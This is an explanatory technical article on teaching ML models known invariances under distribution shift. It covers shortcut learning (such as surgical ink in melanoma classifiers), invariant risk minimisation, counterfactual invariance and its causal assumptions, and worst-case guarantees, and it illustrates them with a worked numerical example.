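# Encoding known invariances under distribution shift: augmentation, stress testing and robust optimisation

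## Why a model must be told which features to ignore

A machine-learning model is invariant to a feature of its input if changing only that feature leaves its prediction the same. Developers often know before training which invariances they want. For example, a model that reads a diagnosis from a clinical note should not be affected by the doctor's writing style, and a model that recognises cows should recognise them on both grass and sand. Standard training gives developers no way to specify these invariances. Researchers have developed several methods for doing so, and some theory about when those methods help.

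Most models that predict a label are trained in the same way. A developer collects labelled examples, chooses a loss function that scores how bad each prediction is, and searches for the model with the lowest average loss on the examples. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or plain training. To check the result, the developer sets aside a random part of the data before training and measures the model's accuracy on it. This held-out accuracy is a good estimate of accuracy in use if the inputs in use come from the same source as the training data, but often they do not. A difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use is called a distribution shift, and held-out accuracy is not necessarily a good estimate of accuracy under such a shift.

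### Surgical ink and skin cancer

Doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with violet surgical ink, and photographs of marked lesions end up in the datasets that developers use to train melanoma detectors. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how the ink affects a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images. Researchers photographed 130 lesions, 23 melanomas and 107 benign moles, first without ink and then with it. The network wrongly classified 17 of the benign moles as melanoma without ink and 58 with it. When the researchers cropped the marked pictures to show only the lesion, the number of false positives fell to 3.

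The marked and unmarked pictures showed the same lesions, so comparing them gives strong evidence that the marking itself raised the scores. The researchers suggest that many melanomas in the training images were marked, so the network learned to associate ink with cancer. This explanation is less certain because they inferred it from the network's behaviour. The network also did better on the cropped pictures than on the unmarked ones, so cropping probably removed other distractions along with the ink.

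The ink is an irrelevant attribute, written Z, which is a feature of the input that the developer has decided should not affect the prediction. The lesion's shape and colouring are core features, the parts of the input that are relevant to the label and are not affected by Z. If ink is associated with melanoma in the training data but may not be elsewhere, the association is a spurious correlation, and a model that relies on it has taken a shortcut.

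The word "decided" in the first of these definitions leaves room for judgement. Ink is real evidence of cancer because it records a doctor's suspicion, but it is the wrong evidence for a device meant to help form that suspicion, often before anyone has made a mark. Other definitions also depend on judgement. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a correlation spurious when a model depends on something that an analyst thinks should not matter. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in future as it did in the past. The training data contains neither a system's purpose nor our expectations about its future.

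Shortcuts of this sort are common in medicine. Rulers, colour charts and hair can act as shortcuts in pictures of skin, just as ink can, according to *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification using deep learning*. *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* deals with shortcuts created by the equipment visible in videos of gallbladder surgery. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a pneumonia detector that could identify which hospital system had produced an X-ray, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Combining this with each hospital's rate of pneumonia gave reasonably good predictions, even though the detector had learned little about pneumonia. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

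### Two causes, and why held-out accuracy detects neither

In the ink case, the shortcut may be a result of successful training, which more data or a better optimiser would not fix. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that the doctor who drew the mark may have used information that is missing from the picture. If so, a predictor that ignores ink cannot match the accuracy of one that uses it on images from the same source. This creates a structural conflict between the developer's goal and the training objective, and plain training produces a model that uses the shortcut because doing so lowers the average loss. More images from the same clinics would only give a more precise estimate of the association between ink and melanoma.

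The other cause can arise without any conflict, when several rules fit the training data equally well. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task using shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use position, and its accuracy dropped to chance once the researchers moved the shapes around. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance. An arbitrary choice such as the random seed may determine which predictor it returns. In their experiments, models with nearly equal held-out performance behaved quite differently on tests aimed at specific weaknesses.

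If a defect comes from structural conflict, retraining with a new seed should reproduce it, and removing the shortcut lowers accuracy on data like the training data. If it comes from underspecification, retrained models may differ from one another, and the right predictor may already be among the candidates, with no loss of accuracy.

Held-out accuracy doesn't help with either structural conflict or underspecification. A random split puts ink beside the same share of melanomas in the held-out data as in the training data, so under structural conflict the shortcut raises the held-out score, and a developer who picks the highest-scoring model picks one that uses the shortcut. Under underspecification, the candidate models have the same held-out score. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a protocol for testing software that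 grades prostate biopsies, had to account for this problem. Its slides came from different clinics and scanners with different mixes of disease grades, so a model could use the look of a scanner as a clue to the grade. According to the protocol, the results will be too optimistic if the validation slides have the same bias. Using a larger data set doesn't solve the problem, because even large and varied data sets contain systematic biases, as Geirhos and colleagues note.

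### A worked example

An artificial training set might contain 1,000 images, 500 of melanomas (Y = 1) and 500 of benign moles (Y = 0). The core feature is an irregular border, which appears in 80% of the melanomas and 20% of the benign moles, so it agrees with the label 80% of the time. The irrelevant attribute Z is ink, which appears in 90% of the melanoma images and 10% of the benign ones, so it agrees with the label 90% of the time. Border and ink are independent given the label, so among melanomas, for example, ink is equally common with irregular and smooth borders. The number of melanomas with both an irregular border and ink is therefore 500 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 360, and the other counts follow in the same way.

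| Border (core feature) | Ink (Z) | Melanomas | Benign moles | Share that are melanomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Yes | 360 | 10 | 97% |
| Irregular | No | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| Smooth | Yes | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| Smooth | No | 10 | 360 | 3% |

The predictor with the fewest errors on the training data gives the more common label in each row. That label is "melanoma" in both rows with ink and "benign" in both rows without it. Its output therefore depends only on Z, and it is right on 360 + 90 + 90 + 360 = 900 images, or 90%.

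An irregular border multiplies the odds of melanoma by 4 (80 to 20), and ink multiplies them by 9 (90 to 10). The two are independent given the label, so the factors multiply. When both indicate melanoma, the odds are 36 to 1. When they disagree, the odds are 9 to 4 in favour of the label the ink indicates. The border therefore affects how confident a well-fitted model should be, but never which label it predicts. A predictor that uses only the border gets 800 images right, or 80%, and does worse than the ink predictor on any held-out sample of reasonable size.

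Both predictors might then be used at a clinic where ink agrees with the label only 10% of the time, perhaps because staff there mark the moles that a doctor has already cleared. The relation between border and label is unchanged.

| Predictor | Accuracy where Z agrees with Y 90% of the time | Accuracy where Z agrees with Y 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Follows ink (Z) only | 90% | 10% |
| Follows border (core feature) only | 80% | 80% |

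The ink predictor's accuracy always equals the rate at which ink agrees with the label, so it beats the border predictor wherever that rate is above 80%. A developer who chooses the border predictor gives up ten points of accuracy on the training distribution to protect against the rate falling below 80%. If no such fall is expected, and there is no separate objection to using Z (fairness, say), the developer gains nothing by this choice. The border predictor is not the best possible one at the new clinic either, because someone who knew the new rate in advance would reverse the ink predictor's predictions and score 90%.

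This is a small example of structural conflict, and changing two numbers turns it into an example of underspecification. If border and ink both agree with the label on every training image, the two middle rows of the first table are empty, both predictors score 100%, and no held-out image can distinguish them.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, analysed a model with the same structure. Their core feature agrees with the label 75% of the time and their irrelevant attribute 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the training set. Plain training produces a model that follows the irrelevant attribute and is wrong 90% of the time once the correlation reverses. In a second version, the spurious correlation was weaker than the core feature and did less damage. The model's predicted labels followed the core feature, but the irrelevant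 attribute still distorted its confidence.

With real inputs, a model has to extract Z from pixels or words before it can use it. In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Creager and colleagues built a comparable task from comments on news articles. The label was whether a comment was toxic, and Z was whether it concerned a particular demographic group. Z agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another and 10% in the test set. They estimated that a model using only Z would score about 10% on the test set and a fully invariant one about 80%. When Z marked comments about Black people, a model with plain training scored 85.3% on data like the training data and 48.2% on the test set. The test score was worse than guessing but far above 10%, probably because Z was hard to extract from the text and the model relied partly on other features. When the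 researchers supplied Z directly and reduced each comment to an average of its word vectors, test accuracy fell to 12%.

### Known and inferred invariances

In the worked example somebody knows that the ink is irrelevant, but a developer who doesn't know this might still discover it by comparing data from several sources, or environments. This is the aim of invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues. Suppose that ink agrees with the label 90% of the time at one hospital and 80% at another, while the border agrees 80% of the time at both. Only the ink's relation to the label varies, so a method that keeps only stable relations should drop the ink without being told to. IRM looks for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. The practical version adds a penalty to the average loss, which grows if rescaling the model's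 output would improve the fit in any single environment. On handwritten digits with a misleading colour, plain training scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% after the correlation reversed, IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%, and a model that never saw the colour scored 73.0% after the reversal. However, the spurious correlation has to vary across the training environments, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses, and developers usually have few environments and limited data from each, a problem that *Against All Likelihood* (2026) calls doubly underspecified. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved for a linear model that IRM needs more environments than there are unstable feature dimensions. For non-linear models they showed that a nearly optimal solution can have almost zero accuracy once the correlations reverse. Kamath and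 colleagues found a simple case in which the practical version had a loss of 0.38 after the reversal, against 0.28 for plain training. Even where the data suffice to identify the stable features, finding them may be computationally infeasible, as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) showed under a hardness assumption in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*

A method that infers invariances may also find an unwanted one. In the toxicity task, IRM did better than plain training for three of the four demographic attributes, but Adragna and colleagues concluded that it was relying on comment length. Length happened to predict toxicity in every environment they had built, but it would be a poor predictor on a platform with a tight character limit.

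A developer who knows Z in advance does not have to guess it from a handful of environments, but must be right that Z is irrelevant and must have some way to record or edit it. Four tools use this knowledge. A stress test evaluates the model on inputs designed for the purpose, such as pictures of the same mole with and without ink, to check a stated requirement that ordinary held-out data do not check. Counterfactual data augmentation adds edited copies of training examples, in the simplest case the same lesion with the ink painted out and the label unchanged. A causal penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows when the model's outputs vary with Z. The form of this term depends on how Z, the input and the label cause one another. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) divides the training data into groups, such as benign moles with ink, and minimises the loss of whichever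 group the model currently performs worst on.

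## Writing down the invariance and the causal structure behind it

All four tools start from the same knowledge, that ink should not matter, and a developer has to state that knowledge precisely before using any of them. Doing so takes four decisions, in this order:

1. Name Z and the values it can take.
2. Ask whether changing Z could change the true label.
3. Decide whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.
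4. Decide whether Z and the label go together because of a common cause or because of how someone selected the data.

Naming Z and checking the label establish what the model should do. Assumptions about how the data arose, specifically the direction of causation and the source of the association, determine which penalty fits the problem and which guarantees hold for an invariant model under distribution shift.

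### The definition

Veitch and colleagues turned the requirement into an equation. X stands for the input and f for the predictor, so f(X) is the prediction. X(z) is the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and all else had stayed the same. The predictor is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) for all z and z',

where z and z' are any two values of Z. (The equation may fail on a set of inputs that has probability zero.) In the worked example, Z is 1 with ink and 0 without it, so X(1) and X(0) are pictures of the same lesion with and without ink. Most datasets contain only one of the two, and the missing one is a counterfactual example.

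The border predictor satisfies the equation, and the ink predictor violates it for every lesion. A well-fitted model that uses both features also violates it, because it gives a lesion with an irregular border a 97% chance of melanoma with ink and 31% without. Even a shift from 97% to 96% would violate it, although the predicted label would stay the same.

In practice, developers allow some tolerance. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) study classifiers that score online comments for toxicity. They accept a classifier if its scores for a comment and each edited version differ by no more than a chosen amount. A language model that writes free text needs an even looser standard, since two equally good answers can use different words. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues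 (2026) compare answers to prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. They ask for roughly the same distribution of advice, assumptions and tone, but let names and pronouns differ.

The equation applies to each input separately, and averages can hide violations. Suppose a predictor outputs "melanoma" when a lesion has exactly one of two features, an irregular border or ink. If 500 of 1,000 lesions have irregular borders, the predictor labels 500 lesions as melanoma whether all of them have ink or none do. Yet adding or removing ink changes its output for every lesion. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) uses the same construction to show that a definition based on the distribution of outcomes can be weaker than one that, like the equation above, compares outcomes case by case.

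### Could changing Z change the true label?

In a study by Garg and colleagues, a baseline model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Neither sentence is an insult, so the scores should match. But "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight", and a model that had to score them equally would either miss the insult or flag a harmless remark. Garg and colleagues call pairs like the second asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that requiring equal predictions for them can harm the more vulnerable group.

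Methods that edit Z and keep the original label assume that the edit doesn't change the true label. This label-preservation assumption can fail even for small edits. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (Balashankar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of changing "This movie is great" to "This movie is supposed to be great", which can turn praise into a complaint. Replacing "three children" with "many children" can change whether one sentence follows from another.

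Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) state a stricter version of the assumption in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. They treat an editor as a function that takes a text and a target value of Z and returns a new text. The new text must have that value of Z and exactly the same label-relevant content as the original. In their example of predicting a person's occupation from a biography, an edit that changes gender may alter names and pronouns but not the job responsibilities.

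The stricter version is more useful for pictures. Drawing ink on a mole never changes the result of a biopsy, so the label stays correct. But the ink may cover an irregular border, which removes that evidence from the edited picture. A model required to make the same prediction for both pictures would have to ignore the border even in the picture that shows it.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) checks every edit instead of assuming that it preserves the label. A language model rewrites the text to remove a suspected shortcut, a program confirms that the shortcut is gone, and a second language model judges whether the meaning relevant to the label remains. Rejected edits go back to the first model with feedback. This catches some bad edits, though the judging model can be wrong.

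The true label may also differ from the recorded one. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, discuss software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Suppose that race affects whether the authorities report and prosecute a crime, for example through police bias, but not whether the person commits it. Changing Z, which here is race, would then change the recorded label but not the true one. A developer who looked only at the records would wrongly conclude that race is relevant.

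Whether an answer should be invariant is often unclear. Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of prompts, each differing only in race or gender, and had a language model sort them under a policy developed with domain experts. It labelled 1,737 pairs invariant, such as requests for cooking instructions from a Black and a white user. Another 379 were dependent, meaning that the correct answers must differ, as with requests for notable female and male filmmakers. The remaining 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, were agnostic, because both a tailored and a neutral answer seemed reasonable. About a third of the pairs therefore fell outside the invariant class. Demir and colleagues describe these labels as "contestable normative claims" and chose not to release their scoring rubrics, to avoid presenting them as ground truth.

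### Does the label cause the input?

Prediction is causal when the input causes the label and anti-causal when the label causes the input. In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) offer a working rule for deciding which applies. The input causes the label if the input existed first and someone produced the label on the basis of it, and the reverse holds if someone produced the input from an existing label. Order alone doesn't establish causation, because a third factor could have produced both. Manipulating a cause may change its effect, but manipulating an effect doesn't change its cause.

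Under this rule, summarising an article is causal prediction, and inferring an author's attributes from a text is anti-causal. Some tasks, such as predicting a message's intent, can be either. The task is anti-causal if writers state their intent before writing the message, and causal if other people read the message and annotate its intent. Jin and colleagues say that developers often combine datasets without regard to these differences.

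Suppose the label in the worked example comes from a biopsy. The disease shapes the border, so the label causes the input and the prediction is anti-causal. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) assume a similar structure for photographs, with the object as the label and the background as Z. If dermatologists had instead labelled the lesions from the photographs, the input would cause the label. The ink might then influence their opinions, so the developer would have to check again whether changing Z could change the label.

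The causal direction can be impossible to check. Veitch and colleagues treat star ratings as causes of the accompanying reviews. Lyu and Jin (2023), in *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, point out that a reviewer may choose a rating and then justify it, or may describe an experience and weigh the good and bad points before settling on a rating. In a third process, an annotator reads the review and infers the rating. *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?* (2024) notes that researchers can't trace the individual users behind established datasets of Yelp, Amazon and app reviews to ask which process they followed. Assigning a single direction to such a dataset is therefore an assumption that may hold for only some reviewers.

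### Splitting the input into three parts

A text has many properties that might be related to Z or the label, such as topic, tone and writing quality, and there are too many to list. Veitch and colleagues instead divide the input into three parts according to their causal links.

| Part of the input | Causal links | Predicting a review's helpfulness (Z = sentiment) | Predicting a film's star rating (Z = genre) |
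|---|---|---|---|
| Core part, X_core | Z does not affect it; it may be linked to Y | Topic | General praise or complaint |
| Z-only part | Z may affect it; it has no causal link to Y | Cheerful or gloomy wording | Mentions of spaceships or weddings |
| Shared part | It has causal links to both Z and Y | Length and detail | Mentions of Adam Sandler |

In the helpfulness case, Y is based on votes from people who have read the review, so the input causes the label. The developer wants sentiment to be irrelevant but finds that changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction. The topic belongs to the core part if it affects helpfulness and is not affected by sentiment. Length belongs to the shared part, because an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful.

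Review length also shows why the meaning of X(z) matters. If the reviewer had been less enthusiastic, the review might have been shorter. Swapping one adjective doesn't change the length, so it captures only part of the counterfactual. A predictor that relied on length could pass every test based on such swaps and still violate the definition.

In the film case the rating causes the text, so the prediction is anti-causal. Changing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, to "Hugh Grant", a romance actor, changes the predicted rating, which the developer doesn't want. Both the genre and the rating can affect whether a review mentions Sandler. Suppose he tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other genres. Among reviews that mention him, comedies then have a higher expected rating than other films, even if genre and rating are unrelated across all films. The mention is a collider, a variable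 with two causes, and conditioning on a collider typically makes its causes dependent.

Veitch and colleagues prove that, when Z takes discrete values, the input has a core part such that a predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends only on that part. A counterfactually invariant predictor therefore cannot use the shared part or the Z-only part, even if a feature such as length would help predict helpfulness on every website.

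Veitch and colleagues note that using genre to predict sentiment may be reasonable in some applications. A studio that wants the most accurate forecast of a film's ratings might keep genre, while a researcher comparing how warmly critics write about different genres would want to exclude it.

### Common cause or selection

Z and Y can also be associated without either affecting the other, because an unobserved common cause affects both (confounding). For example, book reviewers may write more cheerfully than clothing reviewers, and book buyers may be more likely to mark reviews as helpful. Positive sentiment and helpfulness are then associated because both depend on the type of product.

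Selection creates an association between Z and Y when the chance that an example enters the dataset depends on both. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and that most romantic comedies reach this number but only excellent horror films do. Horror films will have higher ratings in the dataset than in general. Anthis and Veitch give a medical example, in which people with a disease and people of a certain socioeconomic status are both more likely to have laboratory tests. Selection will then create an association between status and disease in a dataset of test results.

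Either mechanism could have produced the counts in the worked example. For confounding, suppose two hospitals supplied 500 images each. One marks every lesion and sent 450 melanomas and 50 benign moles, and the other marks none and sent 50 melanomas and 450 benign moles. Ink then appears in 90% of the melanoma images and 10% of the benign ones, as before. For selection, suppose an archive held 450 images of each combination of ink and diagnosis, so the two were unrelated. A curator who wanted teaching cases where the ink matched the diagnosis kept all the inked melanomas, all the unmarked benign moles and only 50 of each other combination. This gives 1,000 images with the same counts, provided the curator did not also select on the border.

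No analysis of these 1,000 images could tell the two histories apart, so the developer has to find out how they were collected. This matters most when the input causes the label, because confounding and selection then require different penalties. Knowing how the images were collected also suggests what might change later. If the hospital that marks every lesion began to receive mostly benign moles, the association between ink and melanoma would weaken or reverse, even if melanomas looked the same as before.

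Real ink may fit neither history. A doctor may mark a lesion because its border looks irregular, in which case the disease affects the ink through the border and the doctor's suspicion. Veitch and colleagues include no such path in their graphs. They acknowledge a related limitation. If a common cause links the core part to Z, their procedure discards more information than it needs to.

The simplest situation is one where the shared part adds nothing. The association between Y and Z is purely spurious if

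Y ⊥ X | X_core, Z,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". In words, once Z is known, only the core part of the input helps to predict the label. The worked example meets this condition because the pictures contain nothing relevant except the border and the presence of ink. It would fail if doctors drew thicker rings around the lesions that worried them most. Knowing that a picture contains ink would then leave something to learn from the thickness of the ring.

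### The link with counterfactual fairness

When Z is a protected attribute such as race or sex, counterfactual invariance is the same as counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to a different group. Fawkes and Evans show that the original definition of counterfactual fairness is equivalent to Veitch and colleagues' equation.

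Defining X(z) is much harder here than it is for ink. Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a Black defendant whose risk assessment draws on where he has lived, his jobs and his criminal record. They leave open whether the counterfactual Bob is a man born to white parents or one whose parents were themselves born to white parents, and whether he grew up in the same neighbourhood. Garg and colleagues avoid the question by changing only the identity words in a text, which is a well-defined but much narrower edit.

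A broad reading of Z also leaves the model with few usable inputs. Fawkes and Evans prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only counterfactually invariant predictors are those that use only inputs unaffected by Z. If race has affected every item in Bob's file, the only invariant predictor is almost always a constant, which gives every defendant the same score. A developer who wants a useful model then has to choose a narrower Z, such as the mention of race in the file, and accept that the model may still depend on race through everything else.

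## What an invariant predictor is guaranteed when the data shift

In the worked example, the border predictor scored 80% at both clinics because the clinics differed only in how often ink agreed with the label. No method protects against every possible change, so any guarantee has to start from an assumption about what can change. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) proves that for any algorithm given only inputs and labels from a single source, there is a family of distributions on which some predictor is always 90% accurate, while the algorithm does no better than chance on at least one of them. The worked example suggests why. Nothing in the 1,000 images shows that the border is the stable feature and ink the unstable one, so an algorithm that favoured the border would fail if the roles were reversed.

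### The shifts covered

Veitch and colleagues call two distributions causally compatible if they share a causal graph and a distribution of labels, and differ only in the non-causal link between Z and Y. This link can change because the unobserved common cause becomes more or less frequent, or because the selection rule changes, as when a model trained only on films with many reviews is then used to rate all films.

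For the case where the label causes the input, Makar and colleagues write the family as a product of four factors:

P(X | X_core, Z) × P(X_core | Y) × P(Y) × P(Z | Y)

Only the last factor may change, so at every compatible clinic half of the lesions are melanomas, and irregular borders appear in 80% of the melanomas and 20% of the benign moles. The share of melanomas with ink and the share of benign moles with ink can each be anything from 0% to 100%.

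### The best invariant predictor stays the best

Suppose a developer considers every counterfactually invariant predictor and picks the one with the lowest average loss on the training distribution. The loss is either squared error or cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the true label a low probability. Veitch and colleagues prove (their Theorem 4.2) that this predictor also has the lowest loss of all invariant predictors on any causally compatible distribution, provided that one of these descriptions fits the data:

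- The label causes the input.
- The input causes the label, and the association between Z and Y is purely spurious and involves selection but no confounding.
- The input causes the label, the association is purely spurious and involves confounding but no selection, and the core part has an additive effect on the label.

The developer needs no data from the new setting to find the best invariant predictor. An invariant predictor can use only the core part of the input, and under either loss its best prediction is the expected label, E[Y | X_core]. If a shift doesn't change this quantity, it doesn't change the best invariant predictor. When the label causes the input, Bayes' rule gives E[Y | X_core] from P(X_core | Y) and P(Y), and neither changes. A lesion with an irregular border therefore has an 80% chance of being a melanoma at every compatible clinic. The argument for selection is essentially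 the same.

Under confounding, the guarantee also requires additivity. Suppose that dermatologists label lesions from photographs, so the input causes the label. Clinic A labels 90% of lesions with irregular borders and 10% of those with smooth borders as melanoma, while clinic B labels 50% of each as melanoma. Clinic A inks every lesion and clinic B inks none. If half of the lesions at each clinic have irregular borders, both clinics label half of their images as melanoma. In a training set drawn equally from the two clinics, a lesion with an irregular border has a 70% chance of being labelled melanoma. If all later images come from clinic B, that chance is 50%, even though the causal graph and the label frequencies are unchanged.

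The problem is that the clinic changes how much the border matters. Additivity rules this out by assuming that

Y = g(X_core) + h(U) + noise,

where U is the unobserved common cause and the noise averages zero whatever the core part. U can then raise or lower the expected label, but by the same amount for every border. Since the average label stays fixed, so does the average of h(U). Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, describe the wider problem: when a cause of the outcome is unobserved, a shift in it can alter the relation between the outcome and its observed causes.

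### Is the error itself unchanged?

Theorem 4.2 ranks invariant predictors against one another, but it does not give the size of their errors or compare them with predictors that use Z.

A stronger result holds when the label causes the input. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, prove that a predictor has the same average loss across the whole family if its output is independent of Z given the label. Such a predictor has the same average loss on melanomas with and without ink, and likewise on benign moles, so changing how many lesions of each kind have ink cannot change its average loss overall.

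They tested this on 21,232 chest X-ray studies, with pneumonia as the label and the patient's sex as Z. In the training data, 90% of the patients with pneumonia were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. Six test sets varied this association while keeping the share of pneumonia cases fixed. A network with plain training did best on data like the training data, but its performance fell quickly as the association changed. A network trained with a penalty for depending on sex did worse on data like the training data but better on the test sets that differed most from it.

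A predictor can also remain the best invariant one while its error grows. Suppose the label is a severity score, the sum of an amount set by the border and an effect of the clinic. In training, the clinic effects are +1 and −1 in equal numbers, and in use they are +3 and −3. Their average is zero in both cases, so the best prediction from the border is the same, but the squared error due to the clinics rises from 1 to 9. These distributions are not strictly causally compatible, because the scores are more spread out in use. But the proof for the additive case relies only on the average label, so the predictor is still the best invariant one despite its larger error. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, reach a similar conclusion for shifts that change the inputs. A predictor based on the direct causes of the label has constant squared error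 if the noise is additive and independent of those causes. Otherwise the error can rise when hard cases become more common.

These results assume exact independence or invariance, which training rarely achieves. Makar and colleagues give a bound for approximate independence using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions. They reweight the data so that ink and diagnosis are unrelated, then compare the model's internal representations of images with and without ink. If the MMD between these two groups of representations is at most τ, the loss on any distribution in the family exceeds the loss on the reweighted data by less than 2τ. The bound holds only if the representation determines the label exactly, so it would not cover the worked example, where the border is wrong 20% of the time.

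### Best in the worst case

A developer who knows only that the new data will be causally compatible might choose the predictor with the lowest worst-case loss across compatible distributions. Veitch and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.4) that this is the best invariant predictor if the conditions of Theorem 4.2 hold, the association is purely spurious and the training data have overlap. Overlap means that every value of Z that occurs with one label also occurs with another. The worked example has overlap, with ink on 450 melanomas and 50 benign moles.

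The proof constructs a distribution on which a predictor that uses Z does badly. The ink predictor's advantage comes from melanomas with ink and benign moles without it. If a selection rule kept only benign moles with ink and melanomas without it, all of the predictor's predictions would be wrong. Overlap ensures that such images exist.

If the association is not purely spurious, the invariant predictor may discard information that helps everywhere. Suppose Z is whether a doctor has applied a dye that turns blue only on melanomas. A blue lesion is then a melanoma at every compatible clinic, but an invariant predictor cannot use the blue colour because withholding the dye would remove it. If the picture shows nothing else of use, that predictor gives every lesion a 50% chance of melanoma. A predictor that gave blue lesions 100% and all others 50% would never do worse, and it would do better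 wherever doctors had dyed a melanoma.

Kühne and colleagues found a similar counterexample. A test result always matches the label in one mode and is wrong with probability p < 1/2 in the other. Someone can change the mode after seeing the predictor. Their invariant method drops the test result because the mode affects it, so it always predicts 50% and has an average squared error of 0.25. A predictor that uses both the result and the mode has an average squared error of at most p(1 − p), or 0.09 if p is 0.1, however the mode is chosen.

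However, features that mix Z with the label can also be dangerous. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a feature equal to the label plus Z plus noise. This feature rises with the label when Z and the label are unrelated, but falls as the label rises if Z tends to equal minus twice the label. Excluding every feature that Z affects protects against this reversal, but also excludes the blue dye.

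Worst-case protection is most useful when large shifts are plausible. In a simulation by Zuo and Wang, the outcome is the sum of two causes and some noise. The model can use only one of the causes and a proxy, a feature that does not cause the outcome but carries information about the unobserved cause. With the variances they chose, the expected squared error is 2 without the proxy and 1.5 with it. If a shift adds noise to the proxy, a model fitted with the proxy before the shift still has the lower error as long as the variance of the added noise is below 2. Causal predictors are the safest choice if the noise could be arbitrarily large, but Zuo and Wang note that in practice these predictors often do no better than plain training.

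### The break-even point

In the worked example, ignoring Z lowers accuracy on the training distribution by 10 points and raises accuracy in use only if ink agrees with the label less than 80% of the time there. When agreement is between 20% and 80%, the border is stronger evidence than the ink, and no predictor based on the two, invariant or not, is more accurate than the border predictor, which labels 80% of lesions correctly.

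The break-even point depends on the error measure. Under cross-entropy, which takes confidence into account, a well-fitted model that uses both features beats the border predictor until agreement falls below about 74%.

A developer who is unsure about the new clinic can express the break-even point as a probability. Suppose agreement there will be either 90% or 10%. The border predictor loses 10 points of accuracy in the first case and gains 70 in the second, so its expected accuracy is higher if the chance of a reversal is above 10/(10 + 70), or 12.5%.

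The trade-off varies widely on real text. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* compares IRM with plain training in nine combinations of dataset and shortcut type. IRM scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on data like the training data and 6.9 to 58.1 points higher when the shortcut reversed. The chance of a reversal above which IRM is worthwhile would be 63% if the largest loss went with the smallest gain, and 4% if the smallest loss went with the largest gain.

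### How the guarantee fails

Label frequencies may change. Suppose only 10% of the lesions at a new clinic are melanomas, and borders relate to the disease as before. The border predictor still labels 80% of lesions correctly, but a rule that calls every lesion benign is also invariant to ink and gets 90% right. The chance that a lesion with an irregular border is a melanoma has fallen from 80% to 31%. A developer who knows the new frequency can correct the model's probabilities. Group DRO allows for changes in label frequency from the start because it protects against any mix of the groups.

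Even examples meant to illustrate the guarantee can break this condition. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the guarantee to clinical notes from several hospitals, with the hospital as Z, and requires the overall label frequency to stay fixed. In one of its examples, a hospital first supplies notes chosen because they are likely to mention substance abuse, and later supplies notes from its ordinary patients. If the other hospital stays the same, the overall share of notes that mention substance abuse falls, unless the mix of hospitals changes to compensate.

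A change in how the label produces the input breaks the guarantee even when the label frequencies stay the same. If a new camera blurs the pictures so that only 55% of melanomas appear to have irregular borders, the border predictor's accuracy falls to 67.5%, with or without ink. The way the label produces the input can also depend on Z. In Makar and D'Amour's example of diagnosing heart conditions from electrocardiograms, the same condition looks very different in children and adults. If Z is age, their description of the best predictor with constant error no longer applies.

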